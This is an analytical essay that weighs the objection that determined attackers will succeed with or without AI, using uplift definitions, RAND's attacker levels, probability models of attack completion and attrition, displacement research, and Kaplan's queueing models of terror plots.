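# The Objection That Determined Attackers Will Succeed Eventually, With or Without AI

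## What the objection says and the terms needed to judge it

AI companies and governments put a lot of work into keeping AI systems from helping people cause large-scale harm, such as by building a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid. One objection is that this work does little against the attackers who matter most, because attackers with money, skill and patience will succeed eventually, with or without AI, and AI only saves them time.

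In a hypothetical case, a funded group of twelve people is working on an attack that would kill a great many people. The group needs four years without AI and two years with it. Someone who accepts the objection thinks the attack will happen either way and that AI only changes the date. Someone who rejects it asks whether the group would have lasted four years, and how many other groups could last two years but not four. Both agree that AI speeds up the work, but they disagree about how much that matters, which depends a good deal on how one measures AI's contribution.

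### Uplift as a comparison

*Uplift* is the usual word for the difference AI help makes to what an attacker achieves, compared with what the same attacker would achieve without it. Heavy use of AI does not prove uplift. An attacker who consults a chatbot every day for a year has had no uplift if they would have done equally well by the same date using a library.

Published definitions of uplift mostly compare outcomes with AI to outcomes without it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes uplift as how much more harm came about with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Because speed is one of the measures, saved time counts as uplift by definition, but how much it matters is an open question. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply the same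 comparison to whole attack scenarios. They first estimate a "baseline risk" in which attackers make little or no use of AI, and then the "marginal risk" that language models add.

Researchers can't observe the same attack by the same attacker both with and without AI, so they compare groups instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's account of an uplift study, a controlled trial that compares people with access to an AI model to people without it.

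Comparing what attackers can do with and without AI requires deciding which tools "without" includes. The same developer counts only help that goes beyond "other publicly available research or tools". When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it measured uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Attackers in 2026 who cannot get the newest model can still use many older ones, so a 2023 baseline will usually give a bigger figure than a baseline of last year's free models. Both baselines are reasonable. The older one shows what several years of AI progress have added, while the recent one comes closer to what a company would prevent by withholding one model. The recent baseline is often more relevant to the objection, which is about whether withholding help does any good.

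### Time savings, newly enabled success and the attacker's time budget

Uplift can affect an attacker's results in two ways, and the objection depends on the difference between them. Uplift produces *time savings* when the attacker could have succeeded without it but succeeds sooner with it, and *newly enabled success* when the attacker would never have succeeded without it.

The same AI help, whether fast literature searches or rare expert insight, can either speed up an attack that would have succeeded anyway or enable one that would have failed, depending on how long the attacker can keep going. Suppose the invented group needs four years without AI and two with it. If it has the money and nerve to continue for five years, it succeeds either way, and AI only saves it two years. If the money runs out after three years, the group succeeds only with AI, so the same two-year saving leads to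 a newly enabled success. If the money runs out after one year, the group fails either way.

In symbols, let T₀ be the time the project takes without AI, T₁ the shorter time it takes with AI, and B the time the attacker has:

- If B is at least T₀, AI gives time savings.
- If B is at least T₁ but less than T₀, AI gives newly enabled success.
- If B is less than T₁, the attacker fails with or without AI.

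Real projects have no fixed length, only some chance of finishing in any given month and some chance of failing first. The fixed numbers are still enough to show what happens when somebody sets B to infinity. Every project that is possible without AI then falls under the first line. A test that allows unlimited time and checks only whether the attacker finished will score time savings as zero, whether an AI system cut four years to two or to a weekend.

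Any claim about uplift needs an *actor profile*, a stated set of assumptions about an attacker's skill, money, staff, equipment and time. People tend to be careful about skill, with phrases like "a biology graduate" or "a moderately skilled hacker", but vaguer about time. The words "determined" and "patient" add to the vagueness because they can be taken to mean "does not stop until they succeed". If "determined" means that, the objection is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about any real group. A *patient attacker* is better defined as one able and willing to keep working on one project for years, so that whether they succeed remains a question of fact.

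Whether a model enables a success or only speeds it up can depend on the time allowed. In a September 2026 exercise, Anthropic had five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, plan a defence of crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. They had 16 hours and the company's Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model, which, taken at face value, is newly enabled success. However, no second group attempted the task unaided, and the participants were presumably judging what they could do in 16 hours. It would be surprising if seven of nine thought they could not have written such a plan in two years, and with that much time the model might only have made the work quicker.

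The 0-to-4 scale that Anthropic's expert testers use has the same problem, because it measures the help and leaves out the attacker's circumstances. Grade 2 is for specific, actionable help that "saves expert meaningful time" and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, while grade 4 is for rare insights that few experts could supply. The biology experts gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. I think many supporters of the objection would read that as "mere time savings", but saved time decides the outcome for a team whose funding is about to end, and a filled gap may decide it for a lone specialist who has no colleague in the neighbouring field.

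### RAND's five levels of attacker

Few published schemes put a number on an attacker's time. One that does is in a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on how to prevent theft of the weights of advanced AI models (the learned numbers that make a trained model work). It sorts hacking and theft operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each level covers operations roughly comparable to, or less capable than, what a specified group of people could do with a specified amount of time and money.

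| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

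The levels also differ in skill and in what the attacker already has. An OC1 operation starts with no infrastructure, while OC4 and OC5 operations draw on state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. OC3 also includes insiders, who may have little money but already work inside the target.

Other researchers have taken up the scheme. Murray and colleagues suggest it as a standard list of attackers for modelling cyber risk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

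Only OC5 has "years" in the time column. RAND puts "well-resourced terrorist organizations" in OC3, with ten people and several months. These figures describe one operation, and an organisation can last through many operations, so they do not prove that terrorist groups lack patience. They also come from computer security, and a weapons project would need its own numbers. Still, an analyst who used them to describe a well-funded terrorist group would be assuming that the group has a deadline of months, in which case shortening the project can easily determine whether it succeeds.

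The invented group from the opening doesn't fit any category in the table. Its twelve people put it near OC3, but its four years put it at OC5. This happens because RAND combines funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into a single scale. RAND says so openly and advises readers to adjust where their own attacker differs. On a single scale, patience and wealth rise together. That works for deciding how strong defenses should be, but it leaves out the attacker who is patient but not rich, which matters for the present question.

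### Three readings of "eventually"

"Determined attackers will succeed eventually" can mean at least three things. Arguments about it often go wrong because someone defends one meaning and then draws a conclusion from another.

**Near-certainty** is the claim that a particular attacker already has a close to 100 per cent chance of success without AI. It is more believable for some kinds of attacker than for others. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the blogger almauroni takes roughly this view of states. He argues that a country with a biological weapons programme could do fine with well-known agents, so it has little reason to seek out an AI model. By contrast, he thinks an angry loner would probably fail even with AI's help. He is sceptical about AI in both cases, but only his argument about states is the objection discussed here.

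**Someone, somewhere.** Over a long enough period, at least one attacker will succeed. This is a much weaker claim, and it can hold even if nearly every attacker fails. RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that where many attempts are likely, the chance that one of them works is higher. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and 300 attempts, that is about 95 per cent, so an observer of the whole field should expect a success even though each attacker should expect to fail.

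**Futility.** Denying attackers AI help therefore achieves nothing. This is the practical conclusion, and the reason anyone cares about the other two.

The futility claim does not follow from the someone-somewhere claim. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that without AI the world sees ten attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. That gives one successful attack every ten years on average. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, the average becomes one every two and a half years. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one success is about 99.3 per cent without AI and almost 100 per cent with it. Asking only whether an attack eventually happens therefore misses that AI raises the expected number of successful attacks over that period from five to twenty and tends to bring the first one much sooner.

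This is why people who model risk tend to work with rates. Murray and colleagues build their estimates from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. AI could raise any of these, and it would still be just as true that someone will succeed eventually. A companion study of nine cyberattack scenarios, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), estimated that the AI systems of the time raised total risk in seven of them. All four factors contributed across the scenarios, and none dominated. The study advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and its evidence covers only computer attacks. But if its broad picture is right, some of the added risk comes from more attackers and more attempts, which the claim that attackers will succeed eventually does not account for.

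The futility claim holds only if attackers are almost certain to succeed without AI, so that AI could add almost nothing to their chance of success. Suppose a group has a 50 per cent chance of success without AI and an 80 per cent chance with it. Withholding AI then prevents that group's attack in three cases out of ten, even if some other group is bound to succeed eventually. For the claim to hold generally, every kind of attacker the AI system might help must be almost certain to succeed without it, including groups with ten people and several months. Showing this for a state with a thousand specialists and a billion dollars does not establish it for the other attackers in RAND's table.

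Even if every determined attacker were nearly certain to succeed eventually, the objection would still depend on delay having no value. The invented group attacks in year two with AI and in year four without it. Withholding AI achieves nothing here only if the attack is just as bad in year four and nobody would have used the extra two years to prepare for it.

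## The case for the objection

The simplest argument for the objection is the *ceiling argument*, which is correct as arithmetic. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of success without AI, AI can add at most five percentage points, because a probability can't go above 100 per cent. Of twenty such attackers, about nineteen would succeed anyway, so a company that withholds its AI model would stop about one at most. More generally, an attacker whose chance of success without AI is p can gain at most 1 − p from using it.

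The argument depends on the 95 per cent figure, so supporters of the objection need reasons to think attackers would have a high chance of success without AI. They spend most of the rest of their case trying to give such reasons.

One of the few published estimates is much lower. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) looked at individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He estimated that, without advanced AI help, about 20 per cent of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could make such a virus in a lab, compared with about 1 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. In a scenario where AI can coach both the lab work and the planning, the figures rise to 40 and 11 per cent. The rise for bachelor's graduates is part of how Righetti defined the scenario, so it isn't evidence about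 any real model. The unaided 20 per cent is more useful here, and it is far below 100 per cent. But it is one person's judgement about people working more or less alone, and a supporter of the objection can fairly reply that a funded team with years to work would do better.

A different argument limits how much AI can contribute. *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 forum post about openly released AI models, supposes that lack of knowledge makes up 0.1 per cent of the difficulty of building an effective biological weapon and some other obstacle makes up the rest. AI could then remove only the 0.1 per cent. Like the objection, this argument implies that withholding AI does little, but for nearly the opposite reason, which is that the attacker will probably fail with or without help. The two arguments therefore can't both apply to the same attacker. The second also assumes that difficulty divides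 into shares. If a project needs every step, a step that is 0.1 per cent of the work can still stop someone who doesn't know how to do it.

### Being lucky only once

On 12 October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Brighton hotel where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The bomb killed five people but left her unhurt. *On This Day, 1984* (2016), from the republican newspaper An Phoblacht, quotes the IRA's subsequent statement: "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always". Security writers still reason this way. The Center for a New American Security's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) says computer defenders must protect a vast number of possible entry points, while attackers "need only succeed once".

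The ceiling argument needs an attacker who already has a high chance of success without AI, and persistence can provide that chance. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of working. An attacker who can make 14 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and one who can make 59 has a 95 per cent chance. If AI doubles the chance of each attempt to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success over 59 attempts rises only to 99.8 per cent. Over ten attempts, however, it rises from 40 to 65 per cent, so the ceiling only matters for an attacker who can fail dozens of times and carry on.

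The IRA did carry on, but it never killed a prime minister. The only British prime minister assassinated in office was Spencer Perceval, in 1812 (McIntyre, 2024). The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* points out that police caught the bomber, and suggests that the operation could be called a "bungled failure" from the IRA's viewpoint, except as a warning. But Patrick Magee, who went to prison for the bombing, said in a 2000 interview quoted by An Phoblacht that it had destroyed the British strategy of containing the war within Northern Ireland. A supporter of the objection could therefore count Brighton as a political success, but a success on the day is not an example of attackers getting lucky eventually.

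The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a better example of attackers succeeding through patience. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who conceived the plot, took refuge in Afghanistan in 1996 after an earlier plan had failed. He said he proposed a larger version of the eventual attack to Osama bin Laden in the middle of that year, according to *Staff Statement 16* of the official US inquiry. Bin Laden listened but did not commit himself. He approved the idea in early 1999, and the attack followed about two and a half years later.

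The plot took about five years from proposal to attack. It survived an earlier failure and a long wait for a backer, and its planners needed no AI. AI could hardly have shortened the wait, since Mohammed spent roughly half of those five years waiting for somebody else to agree. He also had a strong organisation to take his idea to. The 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* describes al-Qaeda as relying on enterprising field commanders with a good deal of autonomy. A group like that can lose one plan and still have others, so it is more like the attacker in the arithmetic than a lone plotter is.

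Supporters of AI safeguards use the same example. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the 11 September hijackers to show that ideologically motivated terrorists will spend a lot of time and effort. He adds that the motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once", and concludes that AI companies should block help with biological weapons. The "only once" argument repeats the someone-somewhere claim, and it doesn't show that making each attempt easier is harmless.

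### Attackers who needed no tutor

Another argument is that the most dangerous people already have the expertise they need. Amodei himself gives two examples. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins was a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, which killed five people. An AI tutor in basic microbiology probably couldn't have taught Ivins anything.

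Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. If they are right, a safeguard that only keeps beginners from learning the basics does not address the greater threat.

But Ivins and Kaczynski were unusual. Transformer reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and attacks with biological weapons remain extremely rare. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated, since someone who can make a dangerous pathogen usually has a promising career and a lot to lose. On that view, the two cases show that a skilled person who wants to attack can do so without AI, but they are little evidence about people who want to attack and lack the skill, who may be far more numerous.

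Skilled attackers can also gain from AI. Neither man used a contagious agent, and Amodei says they were not able to make or get one. The experts worry about sophisticated attackers partly because of what such people could do with AI. Transformer's example is a disgruntled virology researcher who uses it. In Righetti's scenario, the biologists with doctorates gain 20 percentage points and the science graduates gain ten, though the graduates' chances rise by a much larger multiple.

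The evidence from computer attacks is mixed. In RAND's human trial, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technically trained participants 1.4 times faster. That fits the idea that experts gain less, but the differences were not statistically significant. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* built risk models from estimates produced by language models and found no clear link between how capable an attacker was and how much risk AI added. For operations at RAND's top level, OC5, the estimates suggested that the AI tools of late 2025 would hinder attackers more than help them, because small losses on several factors combined into a large overall effect. This is decent support for the objection as it applied to elite state hackers at that date,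 but not for a general rule that skill makes AI useless.

### The Mossad and the sufficiently skilled intruder

Computer security experts have their own version of the objection, and it is probably the most convincing one. In *This World of Ours*, a comic essay for a computing magazine, James Mickens (2014) makes fun of his field's elaborate "threat models", which describe who might attack a system and how. In practice, he writes, "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad". He recommends strong passwords against a vengeful former partner, and for organised criminals he adds some common sense about which links to click. His suggestions against the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, include "Magical amulets?" and moving into a submarine, and he expects them to fail.

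The argument behind the jokes is that no ordinary person can stop a determined intelligence service, so researchers should stop designing for that case and help people choose better passwords. Someone applying this to AI might say that safeguards are wasted on state-level attackers, who will get what they want regardless.

Schneier (2014) argues more soberly for a similar premise in *Sony Made It Easy, but Any of Us Could Get Hacked*, written after hackers broke into Sony Pictures. He sorts attackers by skill and by focus. Unfocused attackers will accept any victim, so a company can escape them by being safer than its neighbours. The people who stole credit-card numbers from the retailer Home Depot, for example, would have moved on if its systems had been better protected. Skilled and focused attackers want one particular victim, whose security must then beat their skill outright, and often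 it doesn't. Schneier reports that professional testers who imitate such attacks always get in, and he concludes: "Against a sufficiently skilled, funded and motivated attacker, all networks are vulnerable." In *We Stand on the Brink of Global Cyber War, Warns Encryption Guru*, he goes further and says such an attacker "will never fail to get in".

In 2016 Rob Joyce, who then ran the elite hacking unit of the US National Security Agency, told a conference that attackers get into large networks without "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Engadget's *Zero-day exploits aren't as important to the NSA as you think* (2016) quotes him as saying that "persistence and focus will get you in". He explained that his unit got to know a network better than the people who had set it up (Fortune, 2016). If patient study is enough for the NSA, an AI system that finds rare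 flaws may not change which networks the agency can enter.

All three still see value in defence. Mickens wants better passwords because passwords work against nearly everybody. Schneier says that good security makes many attacks harder, costlier and riskier, and may completely stop an attacker who isn't skilled enough. Fortune reports that Joyce gave his talk to tell defenders how to make his job hard. Schneier's sentence is nearly true by definition because of the word "sufficiently", and "determined" can have the same effect in the objection.

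Breaking into networks also differs from most other attacks in that failure does the attacker little harm. A state hacker who fails can try again the next day from an office in another country, and a hired tester has no reason to fear arrest. Somebody building a weapon in secret risks exposure, injury or the loss of scarce materials with each failed attempt. So the experience of Schneier and Joyce is good evidence that elite hackers have a high chance of getting in unaided, but weak evidence about a group like the invented twelve.

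AI may also be moving attackers across Mickens's dividing line between ordinary attackers and the Mossad. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* (May 2026) followed Google's report of the first known case of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day. It argues that AI is sharply reducing the cost, time and expertise needed for such work, so more people can do it. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, September 2026) reported a broader warning from Google's threat researchers. The Mossad was always going to get in, but the objection doesn't account for a criminal gang that can now do some of what the Mossad does.

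### Do blocked attackers go elsewhere?

The objection resembles an older idea in criminology called *displacement*, which holds that if the police or a shopkeeper blocks a crime, the offender will commit it in another place, at another time, or by another method. By the same reasoning, an attacker who can't get an AI's help with one weapon will find another source of help or another weapon.

For ordinary crime, the evidence is mostly against the idea that blocked offenders shift to other targets or methods. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to make particular crimes harder to commit. This kind of displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the 574 observations that could have revealed it. In 27 per cent, crime also fell outside the project's target. Where displacement did occur, it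 was on average smaller than the project's gains.

These counts are rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which hosts the evaluations, warns that many had weak designs and that most did not allow a comparison between displaced and prevented crime. A supporter of the objection can also reasonably reply that many of these offenders were presumably opportunists who, like the Home Depot hackers Schneier describes, don't care much about a particular victim. If even they often fail to move elsewhere, blanket claims about displacement are wrong, but a committed terrorist might still behave differently.

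Terrorists seem to switch to other kinds of attack when one kind becomes harder. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) studied quarterly figures on international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains that terrorist groups, like firms, have scarce resources, and when one kind of attack requires more of them, the groups switch to a similar kind.

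A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, the review found that tighter screening led to about six fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so the review provides less independent confirmation than it seems to. It is still the best evidence for the objection, because it shows attackers responding to a real obstacle by switching to other kinds of attack.

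Attackers did not get past the metal detectors often enough to keep hijackings at their old level. The airport evidence therefore supports the claim that blocked attackers will do something else, which is different from the claim that they will succeed eventually. Whether switching makes the obstacle futile depends on how harmful the substitute attacks are. If a share d of blocked attackers switch to an attack that does h times as much harm as the original would have, then blocking prevents a fraction 1 − d × h of the harm. The airport studies count attacks, which treats every attack as equally harmful and so sets h at 1. But suppose every attacker who can't build a weapon capable of killing 10,000 people turns to one that kills 100. Then d is 1, h is 0.01, and the obstacle has prevented 99 per cent of the deaths.

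The displacement argument is stronger when the substitute is another AI model. An attacker who is refused by one company's model but gets equally good help from another's can continue with the original plan, so h stays close to 1. This is a serious reason to doubt the value of one company's safeguards, but it depends on what other models can do, not on the attacker's patience.

### What the case establishes, and what it assumes

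At its best, the case shows that some attackers are already almost certain to succeed, the clearest example being an intelligence service breaking into an ordinary company network. It also shows that a terrorist group can pursue one plan for five years, and that groups change methods when someone blocks their current one. Supporters have to make further assumptions to extend the case to attackers in general.

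Brighton, 11 September, Kaczynski and Ivins are famous because the attacks took place, so they can't show how often determined attackers succeed. Suppose a hundred groups each begin a five-year project and four succeed. Historians will write many books about the four, and a reader of those books could easily conclude that patient groups tend to succeed, although 96 of the hundred failed. Only a count that includes abandoned and interrupted plots can correct this.

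The case also sets no time limit. In the earlier arithmetic, an attacker needed 59 attempts to reach 95 per cent. At one attempt a year, someone who started at 25 would make the last one at 83. A group can outlast a person by replacing its members, but it has to stay funded, secret and organised throughout. Mohammed's plot took five years. If the authorities had arrested him in the fourth, few people would now cite him as proof that patience works.

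Finally, the attacker has to keep the same goal. Amodei concedes that this may often not happen. He says the best objection to his own fears is that people able to use AI for a biological attack may not carry one out, partly because a process lasting months could demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have. He considers this flimsy protection, since motives can change and ideological terrorists are more persistent. But if many would-be attackers would give up on a project that takes months with AI, more would give up on one that takes several years without it. For those additional people, the time AI saves could determine whether they attack at all.

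## Why time may work against an attacker

One reply to the objection is that a longer project leaves more time for something to go wrong, including the attackers giving up. A group that would succeed if the work took two years may fail if it takes four, even with the same skill and determination.

A project can end early through *attrition*, which covers arrests, deaths, splits, accidents and loss of money. The *opportunity window* may also close, for instance because a software company repairs the flaw that the attackers meant to use. Or the attackers may lose the will to go on, which is called *motivation decay*. The *stopping rate*, s, is the chance per unit of time that any of these ends the project unfinished. When the causes are independent, their rates add up. A group that faces arrest at a rate of 0.3 a year and loss of motivation at 0.2 a year has a stopping rate of 0.5 a year.

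The *completion rate*, c, works against this. It is the chance per unit of time that an unfinished project reaches the point of attack. If c is 0.25 a year, a project takes four years on average if nothing stops it.

### The race between finishing and stopping

Suppose 1,200 groups start work on the same day, each with a completion rate of 0.25 a year and a stopping rate of 0.5. In the first month about 25 finish and about 50 fail, so a third of the projects that end that month end in an attack. Fewer groups remain in the second month, but both numbers shrink in the same proportion, so the share is still a third. This continues until no groups are left, by which time about 400 have finished and 800 have failed.

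In general, as long as both rates stay constant, the chance of ever finishing is

P = c / (c + s)

This formula puts no limit on how long a group may work, yet two-thirds of the 1,200 groups still fail. An attacker can be willing to carry on for ever and still be unlikely to last that long, so patience does not guarantee eventual success.

Suppose AI doubles the completion rate from 0.25 to 0.5 a year. The table shows the effect on three invented attackers who each need four years on average without AI. They differ only in how quickly something tends to stop them.

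| Invented attacker | Stopping rate per year | Average time before something stops it | Chance of finishing without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected state laboratory | 0.025 | 40 years | 91% | 95% |
| Group of twelve | 0.5 | 2 years | 33% | 50% |
| Careless loner | 4 | 3 months | 5.9% | 11.1% |

AI saves a state laboratory and a group of twelve the same amount of work. It adds about four successes per hundred laboratories and about 17 per hundred groups, so the objection is roughly right about the laboratories but wrong about the groups.

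A small speed-up raises P by about P(1 − P) times the fractional increase in speed. (The derivative of c/(c + s) with respect to c is s/(c + s)², and multiplying by c gives P(1 − P).) A speed-up of 1 per cent adds about 0.25 percentage points for an attacker with an even chance, but only 0.08 points for one already at 91 per cent. Where P is close to one, the ceiling argument applies and the objection holds.

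The gain in percentage points is also small where P is close to zero: the loner gains only about five. But that nearly doubles the loner's chance, and if there are many more loners than state laboratories, the total number of extra attacks could be large.

The model also shows why the time AI saves can look harmless to someone who studies only successful attacks. Groups of twelve that finish take an average of 1/(c + s), or 16 months, because most of the slow ones fail first. With AI, the average is 12 months. A historian comparing the successful groups would find that AI had saved them four months, but could easily miss that 50% more groups had succeeded.

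### When the work takes a fixed time

A constant completion rate lets a lucky group finish in its first week, which is unrealistic for a project with many steps that take time. The opposite extreme is a project that always takes exactly T years. The attacker then succeeds only by lasting the whole of T, and with a constant stopping rate the chance of that is

P = exp(−sT)

Halving T turns P into its square root. A four-year project, for example, consists of two two-year stretches. If the chance of surviving each stretch is 50 per cent, the chance of surviving both is 25 per cent. AI that cuts the project to two years therefore raises the chance of success from 25 to 50 per cent. Such a group has about a 71 per cent chance of getting through any single year, so it wouldn't look especially fragile to someone who watched it for a few months.

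Speed usually matters more here than in the constant-rate version. With the stopping rates from the table and a fixed four years of work, the group of twelve's chance of success rises from 14 to 37 per cent. The loner's chance rises from about one in nine million to one in three thousand, which is a huge relative increase but still leaves failure almost certain. The state laboratory's chance rises from 90 to 95 per cent, almost the same as in the constant-rate version. Most real projects probably fall between the two versions, with some steps that nobody can hurry and others that depend on luck.

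### Kaplan's queue of terror plots

Edward Kaplan, a Yale professor who applies mathematics to public services, modeled the same race in *Terror Queues* (2010) using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Terror plots are the customers, and undercover agents or informants are the staff who serve them. Service begins when an agent detects a plot and ends when the authorities break it up. A successful attack is a customer who leaves before being served. Unlike ordinary customers, terrorists try to avoid service, so the agents have to look for them.

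In the basic version of the model, every undetected plot eventually becomes a successful attack, and the authorities always stop a detected plot in time. The model's attackers are therefore at least as determined as those in the objection, since they never give up or run out of money and only detection can stop them.

Kaplan gives an example with 100 new plots a year, each of which would take a year on average to carry out. There are 30 agents, and each free agent detects any given plot at a rate of 0.1 a year. Breaking up a detected plot takes three months on average. In the long run about half of the agents are busy, which leaves 15 free to search. The stopping rate is therefore 15 × 0.1, or 1.5 a year, while the completion rate is 1 a year. The race formula gives 1/(1 + 1.5), so 40 per cent of the plots succeed and the agents stop the rest.

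Kaplan did not calculate what would happen if these plotters worked twice as fast, but his equations imply that successful attacks would rise from 40 a year to about 52. The simple race formula gives 57 because it holds the stopping rate fixed. In the queue model, faster plotters get past agents more often, which leaves fewer plots to follow and more agents free to look for new ones. This cancels some of the plotters' advantage, but well under half.

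In the lecture slides *Terror Queues*, Kaplan (2026) lists four ways to reduce successful attacks: delay the terrorists, detect plots better, break them up sooner, and employ many agents. Delay is listed as a defence in its own right, even though it leaves the attackers' aims and abilities unchanged. AI that shortens an attacker's project has the opposite effect.

### Thirty-five American plots

Applying the model to real cases requires knowing how long plots last. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, collected 35 plots that ended between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011. He found 26 in a database of 1,054 terrorism-related prosecutions, most of which had no connection to a specific plan to attack the country, and nine more in another list. Seven of the 35 plots reached an attempted or completed attack, and the other 28 ended with arrests.

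Nobody knows exactly when a plot begins, perhaps not even the plotters, so Kaplan used court records and news reports to find a probable earliest start date and a definite latest one for each plot. For a conspiracy that started in a California prison, those dates were December 2004, when the leader told a follower to recruit people, and 19 May 2005, by which time another member was researching a target. The plot ended with arrests that August.

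Kaplan could do this for 30 of the plots. He estimated that they lasted 270 days on average, with a standard error of about 40 days, and that 95 per cent of such plots last between 33 and 750 days. These are times until a plot ended in either way, so they do not measure how long the plotters would have needed if the police had left them alone, which could be much longer.

Seven attempts out of 35 plots means that the authorities stopped 80 per cent. According to an account of Kaplan's work by IIASA, an international research institute for systems analysis, his model implies that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the share of plots detected from 80 to 89 per cent. That would double the odds of detection from 4:1 to 8:1.

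The same arithmetic can also favour the plotters. The odds of reaching an attempt were one to four. If every plotter had worked twice as fast while the stopping rate stayed the same, the odds would have been one to two, and the share reaching an attempt would have risen from 20 to 33 per cent, or from seven attempts to about 12. To cancel the increase, the authorities would have needed to double their rate of detection. The FBI had 2,398 special agents working on counterterrorism in 2004, according to Kaplan's post on his staffing research. If detection rises in proportion to staff, doubling it would have taken roughly 2,400 more agents.

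The 33 per cent figure is an illustration rather than a finding. No plotter in the data had help from a modern AI system, and Kaplan did not study what happens when plotters speed up. The seven also include people whose attempts failed, such as Richard Reid, whose shoe bomb failed on an aeroplane in 2001, and the man whose car bomb failed to explode in Times Square in 2010.

The 20 per cent starting point is uncertain too. Kaplan left out plots that collapsed on their own, so his count misses most of the effect of fading motives, quarrels and lack of money. If another 35 plots collapsed unnoticed, only 10 per cent of all 70 plots reached an attempt, and doubling the plotters' speed would raise that to 18 per cent.

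Police stings distort the numbers in the other direction. In one case in the data, a plan to bomb synagogues in the Bronx, an informant posing as an agent of a Pakistani terrorist organisation became "a critical member of the men's plot", according to a newspaper report that Kaplan quotes. Some of the people in such cases might never have organised an attack by themselves. If ten of the 28 arrests (an invented figure) were of this kind, removing them would make the share reaching an attempt 28 per cent, and doubling the speed would raise it to 44 per cent. The police also partly control how long the plot lasts in a sting, so its length is weak evidence about how long plotters survive when left to themselves.

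Kaplan's data support the view that attackers usually lose the race, at least in one country and one decade. They don't show that the slower plots failed because they were slow. That would require comparing plots of different lengths, as the terrorism research centre START did with a set of 504.

### Does the danger come from time or from activity?

The race formula assumes constant rates, but Kaplan's data count against that assumption. In the appendix to his 2012 study, he tested a model in which a plot is equally likely to end on any day. A model with two phases, one for choosing a target and method and another for arranging the attack, fit the data significantly better. In the two-phase model, few plots end in their first weeks, and the chance of ending rises later.

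Kaplan's explanation is that plotters do more as they get closer to an attack, and each action gives agents another chance to notice. He therefore proposes that the chance of detection at any moment is proportional to the chance of attack, and reports that the data are consistent with this. *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots* (Kaplan, 2013) shows that his staffing formulas hold under the same condition. The race formula also holds. If detection is always four times as likely as attack, four-fifths of plots end in detection, even though both rates keep changing.

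But this explanation could undermine the reply to the objection. If plotters get caught because of what they do rather than how long they take, then doing the same things in half the time doubles the rate of detection along with the rate of progress. AI would then only save attackers time, and their chance of finishing would stay at the 20 per cent in Kaplan's data.

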